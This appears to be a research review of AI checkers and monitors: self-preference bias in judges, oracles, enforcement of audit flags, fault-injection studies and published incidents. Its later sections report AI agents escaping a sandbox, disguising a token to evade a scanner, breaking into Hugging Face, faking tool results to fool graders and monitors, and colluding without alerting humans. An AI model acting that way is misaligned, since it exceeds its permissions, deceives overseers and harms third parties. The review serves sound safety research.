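A checker may also prefer work like its own. A high score for its own answer does not prove bias, since the answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores with trusted ratings of the responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each medical judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did.

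Hiding the models' names did almost nothing to remedy the bias in this study, and showing them reduced it by about 8%. The judges seem to favour a familiar kind of answer even when they don't know who wrote it.

That preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds that judges that handle both images and text show a positive bias in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. These studies measure how judges score or rank answers, so they don't directly show how often a critic catches errors. Cuadron and Gupta's coding experiment comes closer, since its GPT reviewers accepted far more of their own wrong code than of other models'.

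### What counts as outside evidence?

A new session or model still leaves the verdict to a model's judgement. An oracle can reduce that dependence, and Dastidar distinguishes three types:

- A deterministic oracle is a program that runs or recalculates the work.
- A planner-mediated oracle is the system's own plan. Each worker returns its result in fixed fields, such as a value, a source and an error type, and the planner compares these with the plan before continuing.
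- A self-reflective oracle is a structured second look by a model, which might split a question into separate claims and judge each one.

Of the types, only the deterministic one supplies evidence from outside the models. The payment record in the shop example is also outside evidence, although nothing recalculates it. Such evidence has limits. For example, recalculating a spreadsheet shows what a formula produces, but not whether the user wanted that formula.

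### The Leni study

Dastidar's July 2026 paper evaluates a business-analysis agent from Leni, the company where he is chief executive. It tests one type of oracle on each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Oracle | Bare or minimal agent | Full system | Gain from the checking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified, 400 spreadsheet tasks | Deterministic | 80.25% | 91.25% | 1.5 points |
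| GAIA, 165 research tasks | Planner-mediated | About 60% | 75.2% | About 1 point, from internal estimates |
| BullshitBench, 100 questions with invented premises | Self-reflective | 87% | 97% | Not separated from the rest |

On the spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 writes formulas with a programming library that doesn't calculate them, so it cannot see their results. The office program LibreOffice then recalculates the whole workbook, and a small model with about 4 billion parameters compares the resulting values with the user's request. If the small model finds a discrepancy, Claude corrects the workbook and the small model checks it again.

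Of the 11 points gained, 9.5 came from better prompts, tools and the agent's own validation of its work. The starting score is less certain than the final one because it comes from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt. The remaining 1.5 points came from six tasks on which recalculation exposed errors that the agent's self-validation had missed. This is direct but slight evidence that an outside oracle catches errors that an agent misses when checking its own work.

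Even so, the checker caught only 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks and approved the other 32, although it had the recalculated values. Dastidar has not yet established why. The paper also reports that 26 tasks entered a second round after the agent changed its work, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags.

Leni tested whether it matters who makes the comparison by keeping the recalculation but giving the comparison back to Claude, which had written the workbooks. Rescues fell from six to two. In a similar swap on BullshitBench, correct rejections of invented premises fell by 4 to 5 points. Dastidar takes this as support for using an independent, specialised observer.

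The counts are too small to establish that. If the two checkers were equally good, eight rescues would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time. Each swap was also run only once.

Unlike Claude, the small model had not written the work, and Leni had also trained it specifically to compare spreadsheet values with requests. It was not wholly independent of Claude, because its training included explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6. Dastidar acknowledges that the test needed a third checker, a frontier model from another company, to separate the effect of independence from that of specialisation.

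The largest gain attributed to checking, 10 points, was on BullshitBench, which has no outside source of truth. That result compares the whole system with a bare model, so it provides little evidence about independence. It does suggest that a structured second check can be useful without such a source. In a control test, the system refused none of 100 difficult but legitimate questions.

### Making the verdict count

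A checker can also be right and have no effect, because the worker or the harness ignores it. Wang separates the two steps. If a checker flags a dangerous plan with probability p_d, and the software stops a flagged plan with probability p_e, then the chance of stopping the plan in one round of review is

p_d · p_e.

Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71. A checker with that p_d stops about 71% of dangerous plans when p_e = 1 and none when p_e = 0, as in the five frameworks described earlier. The reference monitor is based on the same idea, that a program must not be able to overrule the check on it.

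Wang tested this on agents whose plans an attacker had tampered with. The auditor stayed the same and the only change was whether its flag halted the run, so the result is much easier to interpret than a comparison between two models. Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of 203 runs when the software only logged the flag, and in 10.8% of 194 runs when the flag halted the run. In a separate test on 250 harmless runs, the auditor's flags wrongly halted four.

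Enforcement depends on a verdict that software can read. On tasks from AgentDojo, an established security benchmark, attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded in 47.3% of runs with enforcement on. Grok-4's critiques were often so hedged that the software found no clear flag in them.

### Was another model really worse than self-audit?

Wang also compared four defences in 338 runs, all with enforcement on. The workers were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tested on eight tasks under four kinds of attack.

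| Defence | All workers | GPT-5.5 | Haiku | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's model audits its own plan | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Another model audits the plan | 10.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| The system discards a flagged plan and starts again | 5.3% | 0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| A fixed rule compares the plan with a clean one, alongside self-audit | 1.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded. Wang concludes from the first two rows that critique by another model did 2.3 times worse than self-audit. Wang attributes this to AI companies training their models for safety in similar ways, which gives the models the same blind spots.

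The percentages work out to 9 successful attacks in 87 runs with another model as auditor, and 4 in 88 with self-audit. If the two defences were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of self-audit would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Even that figure assumes the runs were independent, but many repeated the same tasks.

The breakdown by worker suggests that the attacks succeeded because of a poor auditor, not a blind spot shared by both models. The main text pairs GPT-5.5 with Opus, and Haiku with GPT-5.5. If Opus audited GPT-5.5's plans and GPT-5.5 audited the other two, then all 13 successful attacks in these rows got past Opus, and none got past GPT-5.5, even when it audited its own plans. A shared blind spot would not produce that pattern, since GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise the attacks that its outside auditor missed. An appendix instead names Grok-4 as GPT-5.5's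 auditor, but that would also point to a poor auditor.

Auditors vary in quality even when they are equally independent. In another of Wang's tests, ten open models audited their own plans. Gemma-3-12B missed 12% to 16% of the harmful steps, while R1-Llama-70B missed 96% to 99%.

The fixed rule halts the agent when its current plan differs too much from a clean reference version, so the system must have a clean version to begin with. The rule let through only one attack in 88 runs, but too few attacks succeeded to show how much it added to the self-audit used alongside it. An attacker allowed to try eight variations got past this defence more than half the time.

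### Which kind has the best support?

For catching errors, the best-supported form of independence is giving the checker different evidence from the worker's. The Leni result is small and comes from a vendor, but Cuadron and Gupta's coding experiment supports the same conclusion. Its reviewers, which had a fresh context and usually a different model from the worker's, barely beat chance, while verdicts from hidden tests helped agents complete more chains. However, hidden tests are an unusually good oracle, and many tasks have nothing comparable.

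The cleanest experiment supports separate enforcement, but that experiment tested only systems under attack and comes from a single author. Separate enforcement makes correct warnings effective, but it doesn't make the checker better at finding errors.

The case for using a different model is weaker, because the experiments seldom separate the checker's independence from its ability. A designer should choose a checker by the measured share of the worker's errors it catches, not by its brand. The evidence that a fresh context helps in itself is the least consistent, but a fresh context requires only one more session and avoids repeated review in the same session, which did worst in Song's test.

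## Do monitors limit the damage done by faulty agents?

Separate enforcement lets a correct warning stop a run, but other agents may already be building on the error. How far the error spreads depends on which agents pass work to which others.

### How an error travels

In a chain, each agent passes its work only to the next. If the shop's planner misreads the owner's request and writes that customers get back the full price, vouchers included, the coder builds the wrong rule and the tester tests for it, because neither has seen the owner's request. A checker could stop the error at any handoff, but stopping it at the first requires the least rework because no other agent has built on it yet.

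In a flat group, every agent exchanges messages with every other, so a mistake reaches all of them at once, but any of them can object. In a hierarchy, one agent receives the results of several others and decides. If two coders work separately and only one misreads the refund rule, the agent above them gets two different refund amounts and has a reason to look closer. But a mistake by the top agent goes to everyone below it.

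In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the damage by planting errors in six systems, two for each structure. They made one agent faulty at a time, using one of two methods. The first rewrites the agent's profile so that the agent keeps doing its job but adds errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice. The second alters the agent's messages instead, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each one. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, 100 translations and 80 comparisons of two answers. The table gives the loss in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

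| Structure | GPT-3.5, rewritten profile | GPT-3.5, altered messages | GPT-4o, rewritten profile | GPT-4o, altered messages | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Both models are now several generations old, so the sizes of these losses are mostly of historical interest. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-70B, the hierarchical structure again lost the least, at 9 to 21 points, compared with 38 to 40 for the flat structure and 35 to 62 for the linear one.

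Two systems per structure is also weak evidence for a ranking. On the programming problems, with GPT-3.5 and altered messages, the hierarchical system AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, as much as the linear system MetaGPT. The other hierarchy, MAD, lost only 8.5. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides, so when one debater is faulty, the judge still has a sound answer to choose. A hierarchy that produces only one answer may lack this protection.

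A hierarchy is also vulnerable at the top. When Huang and colleagues corrupted AgentVerse's solver by rewriting its profile, the system scored 16 on the arithmetic puzzles. Corrupting the critic as well reduced the score to 14, a difference of one puzzle, but corrupting the planner instead of the critic reduced it to 2. If a designer can use only one checker, this is a reason to have it review the plan.

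### A second route to the answer

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking. When messages between agents were faulty, its flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, its sequential design 3.3% and its hierarchical design 3.2%. In the sequential and hierarchical designs, later agents could get the evidence they needed only through the faulty message, while the flat design also had a direct path.

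The two studies are easier to reconcile by comparing how information reaches the deciding agent than by comparing what each design is called. Faults did less damage where that agent had another source for the same information, such as MAD's second debater or the flat design's direct path.

A second path doesn't remove the need for a monitor, however. In a matched set of runs, *When Messages Go Wrong* reports failure rates of 32.1% for the flat design and about 95% for the other two. Silent failures, which nothing in the system flags, made up 51.6% of the flat design's failures but only about 18% of the others'. Multiplying these figures gives silent failures in roughly 17% of runs under all three designs, so the extra path prevented most of the flagged failures but hardly any of the silent ones.

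Other studies also find that groups can tolerate considerable failure. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that resilience to random agent failures rises with the number of agents and the links between them. In classical theory, a group of computers can reliably agree only if fewer than a third are faulty. But in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of language-model agents working on school mathematics still reached consensus when six of seven members were faulty. A plausible reason is that an agent able to solve the problem itself does not have to rely on a vote. This would help only on problems that the non-faulty agents can solve.

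### The Inspector and the Challenger

Huang and colleagues then tested two defences. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on, which gives it the power to edit on the ladder of authority. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's profile, rather than a separate agent, and allows each agent to dispute what it receives.

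They tried both on the two structures that had suffered most. The clearest results are for Self-collab, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, in which the coder was faulty. The figures are percentages of programming problems solved with GPT-3.5.

| Fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
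| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the two defences recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost to the rewritten profile, or 96.4%. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering "up to 96.4%" of the errors made by faulty agents, but the figure is a share of lost performance. With altered messages, the two defences recovered 93% of the loss. Alone, the Challenger recovered 83% of the loss from the rewritten profile and 88% of the loss from altered messages, while the Inspector recovered 95% and 76%. Each problem counts for 0.6 points, so adding the Challenger to the Inspector solved one more problem with the rewritten profile and about ten more with altered messages.

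When no faults were planted, Self-collab still failed nearly a quarter of the problems. Adding the Inspector raised its score by 0.2 points, and adding both defences raised it by 0.6. The defences therefore repaired nearly all the damage from planted faults but almost none of the damage from the agents' own mistakes.

This is probably because the agents shared a model, GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had often written a line correctly before the experimenters corrupted it, so another copy could work out what belonged there. A natural error was often something GPT-3.5 had got wrong in the first place, and the Inspector was no better equipped to correct it. In the same row, the Challenger lowered the score by only 1.6 points when nothing was wrong, which suggests that adding it does little harm.

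An earlier monitor that also edited messages in transit had a much smaller effect. Chan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentMonitor*, put a malicious agent into a system and had a second model rewrite agents' responses. On average, the final output contained 6.2% less harmful content and 1.8% more helpful content.

### Conspicuous errors and quiet ones

Whether an error is stopped depends partly on how noticeable it is. Self-collab runs its code through a compiler, which rejects code with syntax errors but does not detect errors of meaning, such as starting a loop at the wrong number. Planted syntax errors therefore lowered its performance by only 0.6 points, while errors of meaning lowered it by 35.3.

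More corruption can do slightly less harm. When a fifth of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, increasing the share of corrupted lines in those messages from 40% to 60% raised the average score of the six systems from 53.1 to 53.8. Huang and colleagues think the heavier damage prompted other agents to ask for corrections. In one case, an agent in the flat system Camel spotted a planted error and asked for a repair, and another agent fixed an older bug along with it. The bluff in Zhang and colleagues' coding experiments had a similar effect.

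Quiet errors were harder to detect. A code comment claiming that the bug had been fixed led all six systems to accept code that was still wrong.

### A monitor that looks for doubt

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) call an agent "rogue" if its own confusion causes the whole group to fail. They planted no errors and tried to detect a rogue agent before it acted.

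Their main test is a game based on *Guess Who?*. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, and another can see the ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses somebody or 31 turns have passed. In a second version, every agent can see all the suspects and knows a few facts about the culprit. Any of them can end the game with an accusation, so one overconfident agent can lose the game for everyone.

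The monitor ignores what the agents are saying and uses the probabilities behind their words. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token, and entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If the model gives one suspect a 97% probability and another 3%, the entropy is about 0.13, compared with 0.69 at 50% each. The monitor also uses varentropy, which measures how much the surprise varies among the options, and kurtosis, which reflects how far a few options stand out from the rest. It takes the highest value of each measure across the points where the agent names a suspect, then combines these values with the turn number to estimate the chance that the game will succeed. The researchers trained it on 210 games with known outcomes.

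When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software erases the conversation and restarts the game. With one reset allowed, success in the two-agent game rose by 6.1 points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In the second version, the gains were 4.1 to 7.0 points. The largest reported gain, 17.4 points, came from Llama with fourteen suspects and two resets. A single reset made games 1.4 to 1.6 times as long on average.

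These results look better than those of Vasudev and colleagues' mid-run critic, which was accurate but mostly unhelpful. The quality of the monitor mattered in this game.

| Arrangement (Qwen, two-agent game) | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Best alternative baseline | 62.5% | 34.3 |
| Second-best monitor | 69.3% | 34.0 |
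| Best monitor, one reset | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, two resets | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Best monitor, resets only the agent that raised the alarm | 56.6% | 20.1 |

Extra turns alone do not explain the gain, since the best baseline did much worse than the best monitor with one reset despite using more turns. But extra turns probably explain part of the contrast with the mid-run critic. Games with two resets averaged 42.5 turns, well over the limit of 31, so a reset must have given the agents new turns, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' agents got no extra steps.

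Resetting only the agent that raised the alarm did not help, and may have done slight harm. Barbi and colleagues don't establish why, but the result fits the way errors spread between agents. If the agent has already wrongly told its partner that a suspect wears a green hat, the false claim stays in the conversation even when the agent reconsiders its own step.

The reset is harder to use when actions can't be undone. In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishing ground, caught fish can't be put back, so the software could only rerun the latest discussion. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the fish stock survived in 7 of 20 games (35%) without the monitor and 11 of 20 (55%) with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4o's agents always preserved the stock, with or without the monitor. They used it somewhat more efficiently with the monitor, but that gain could also be due to chance.

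Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which the monitor had raised an alarm. In 24, an agent had shared false information. In 8, an agent kept asking about the same suspect, in 4 one lost track of its role, and in 2 one forgot what its partner had told it. The researchers found nothing wrong in the other 12, so about a quarter of the alarms may have been false.

This is good evidence that a monitor that uses little compute can catch some natural errors, though in narrow conditions. Each environment needed its own training games with known outcomes, and the method needs access to the model's probabilities. It also depends on the agent being unsure, so it may miss the error when an agent is confidently wrong about vouchers.

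### Does an orchestrator contain errors?

The games involve a few agents and one simple aim. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT looked at ordinary errors in more varied work, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using nine models and six benchmarks. One model was missing from two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

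In the independent design, three agents work separately and the software joins their answers without comparing them. In the decentralised design, three agents debate. The centralised design has an orchestrator that directs three workers for up to five rounds, and the hybrid design also lets those workers message each other. All the designs have the same total reasoning budget.

| Design | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
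|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 figure is for trace-level amplification, the extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the run records. It doesn't mean seventeen times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails 53% of tasks. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the last column of the table shows the ratios calculated from the overall failure rates. By either calculation, the effect on results is small. The centralised design contained errors far better than the independent one, but it finished no more tasks than an agent working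 alone.

The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 also can't be attributed to monitoring alone, because the orchestrator divides the task, follows progress and writes the final answer as well as cross-checking the workers' reasoning. No design added only a checker to the independent workers. The decentralised design, which has no orchestrator, achieved nearly three quarters of the same reduction through debate among its agents. Those agents are more like Challengers than like agents supervised by an Inspector.

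The orchestrator seems to have caught some kinds of error much better than others. Failures to use facts established earlier fell from 24.1% in the independent design to 8.3% in the centralised one, and contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Accumulated numerical errors fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. An agent that collects the other agents' findings is well placed to notice a gap. A program that recalculates the figures would probably check arithmetic better.

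### A modest prediction and a rough threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict how well a configuration will perform. On configurations held out from the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%. All the measures of coordination, including error amplification, therefore added about one percentage point. They say that the full equation also scores best on AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, but lower AIC values are better, and a simpler version has a lower value in their own results.

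Error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success. The equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer models on the web-research benchmark, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid would be best.

The paper's most relevant finding for monitors is that coordination helps less once a single agent's success rate passes about 45%. On financial analysis, a single agent solved 34.9% of tasks and the centralised team solved 63.1%. On software repair, where the single agent solved 52.2%, every team did slightly worse. The break-even formula for checkers also suggests this pattern.

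The threshold has exceptions on both sides. The decentralised team improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9% of business tasks, and the centralised team did worse than a single agent that solved only 34.4% of command-line tasks. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper claims. The test of whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong gives a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis, but 0.105 once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks. After this correction, the analysis still supports a different and less surprising claim, that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents.

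The teams also had a fixed token budget, so messages between agents used tokens that would otherwise have gone to the task. Adding a monitor to an unchanged worker costs money but doesn't reduce the tokens the worker has for reasoning, so the 45% figure should not be used as a rule for when to remove a monitor.

### Do planted faults stand in for natural ones?

The advantage of planting faults is that the experimenter knows where the error is and can count how often a checker misses it. Waiting for natural errors takes longer, and someone has to work out afterwards what went wrong.

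The faults usually planted in these tests cover a narrow range, though. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of their planted coding errors into types. The largest groups were 23 index and range mistakes and 20 calculation mistakes, and the rest were similar local slips. In Cemri and colleagues' records of real runs, by contrast, most failures were problems of specification or coordination. Some tools create faults that are even less like everyday mistakes. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents one that can delay a message, cut off a model's response or report a missing tool. Those faults are useful for testing the surrounding software, but most of them are easier to notice than a misread voucher rule.

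A failed test can also be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much fault-injection tests prove, distinguishes between a fault spreading and an agent continuing to rely on it after evidence against it has become visible. If the shop's critic approves a wrong refund without having seen the payment record, the test shows a gap in the critic's access but provides little evidence about its judgement.

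The most serious difference between planted faults and natural errors is that experimenters usually plant faults in one agent and leave the checker sound. When an error arises naturally, the worker and checker may share the weakness that caused it, as Self-collab's coder and Inspector probably did. Experiments with planted faults may therefore overstate how well checkers catch natural errors. They may also understate it, because a fault written to escape notice may be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake.

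Planted faults are therefore good evidence of how errors spread and whether a checker is positioned to stop them. Recovery rates like 96.4% are poor predictors of how a monitor will perform in normal work. Barbi and colleagues' gains of 4 to 11 points with one reset are a more realistic guide, although they come from a game. A test closer to normal work would replay errors that a system's own workers have made, in their original context, and count how many the checker stops before another agent uses them.

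## What have monitors caught and missed in real use?

Companies that monitor their own agents have begun to publish accounts of what happened. These accounts seldom include error rates, but they cover real errors rather than planted ones and describe how people responded to alerts.

### A monitor for a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then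 submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable when checked on its own, but the model had openly written, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

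OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, it pauses the session and alerts the user. This counts as a halt on the ladder of authority, but the user can resume the work if the alarm was false, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the monitor ended the run.

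OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. It doesn't give the number of cases, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. The situations probably included some that had shaped the redesign, which would make the test easier than one using only new situations. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions better on long runs, so the improvement in its behaviour since then can't all be attributed to the monitor.

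The examples of low-severity misses are not entirely reassuring. In one, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user without good reason, and tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both attempts did less harm than they might have, but not because of the monitor.

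OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the following several weeks. It has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less. It says this has not weakened the safeguards, but outsiders can't verify that without miss rates from before and after the tuning.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack came from research evaluations, where OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning less extensively than in employees' coding sessions.

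The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on network restrictions to keep the agents off the internet, with a security monitoring tool and on-call staff as backup. The agents could still fetch software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

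In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how often somebody noticed something.

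| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents went on communicating through Artifactory |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
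| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory under heavy use, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

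Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on July 19, 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the attack ended.

On June 27, the tool caught real misconduct, and the staff traced the alert to the right source. In Wang's formula for enforcement, detection succeeded but the chance that anyone would act on it was close to zero, so a more accurate detector would have made no difference that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

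The response on July 5 was stronger but too narrow. Staff closed the security holes they had found and removed the shared password that agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

### Did any agent raise the alarm?

In a flat group, any member can object to what the others are doing, and these agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that had asked obeyed.

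Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. Hundreds of agents could see the misconduct, but that did not replace having a monitor assigned to report it.

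### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams on call can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answers.

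The pause rule may matter more than the wider monitoring, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue. In June, the default was to continue, which failed when staff saw no need to stop the run.

A rule like this is workable only if false alarms are rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose 20,000 agents take 500 actions each and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert on one action in 10,000. Reviewing the resulting 1,000 false alerts would take 500 hours at half an hour each. Reviewers with that workload are likely to start dismissing alerts, as Claude Code users did with approval requests. OpenAI has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate.

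OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran preliminary experiments on records of the attack using "auto-review", a model that checks sensitive actions in its coding product, and reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Both claims are plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI built or improved some of its detection after learning what this attack looked like, and it gives no counts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine safeguards, so their investigation does not confirm or contradict these claims.

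### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. Most of those entries were file fragments, but about 63,000 were individual messages.

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with layers of sub-agents beneath them, to go through this material. In their main method, which they call a sweep, the model went through every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up the surrounding context and wrote a report. The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set and checked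 what they could by hand.

The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That is about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to analyzing the message board and repeating work.

The investigators call their AI assistants "often-unreliable." One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the humans did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

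Their agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI-written account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also not independent, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. The rest ran on an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their assistants lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would not have had this conflict, but it might have shared some of the same blind spots.

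### How well do AI auditors read the records?

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the exact action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six of the other seven. The result also suggests that AI agents can find a specific item in a huge record when they know what they are looking for.

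The monitors did much worse with conduct that nobody had described to them in advance. Some agents had learned to fake tool results, so that a transcript showed a result the command had not produced. The first sweep for deception missed this. A later sweep specifically for tampering led investigators to at least 96 transcripts with faked results, about 7% of the total, but it missed several cases they knew of. They think the real number is somewhat higher.

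This tampering matters for any monitor that reads trajectories. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts. The faked results that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents had to set them up through steps that remained visible.

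METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested AI monitors more directly by having agents try to complete a hidden side task without the monitor noticing. Letting the monitor read GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors already caught it very often without them.

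METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is roughly how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete half the time. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent completed the side task undetected. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps an old, cheap monitor may therefore see its catch rate fall.

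These results support OpenAI's decision to monitor reasoning, at least for now. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their actions from an automated grader but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that relies on reading this reasoning would be much less useful if later models stopped writing down what they intend to do.

### A layered monitor on the market

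Reading everything with a strong model is slow and expensive, so commercial monitors usually filter first. *Announcing Watcher Live*, from the AI safety company Apollo Research, describes one such design in detail. Watcher checks coding agents' actions before they are executed.

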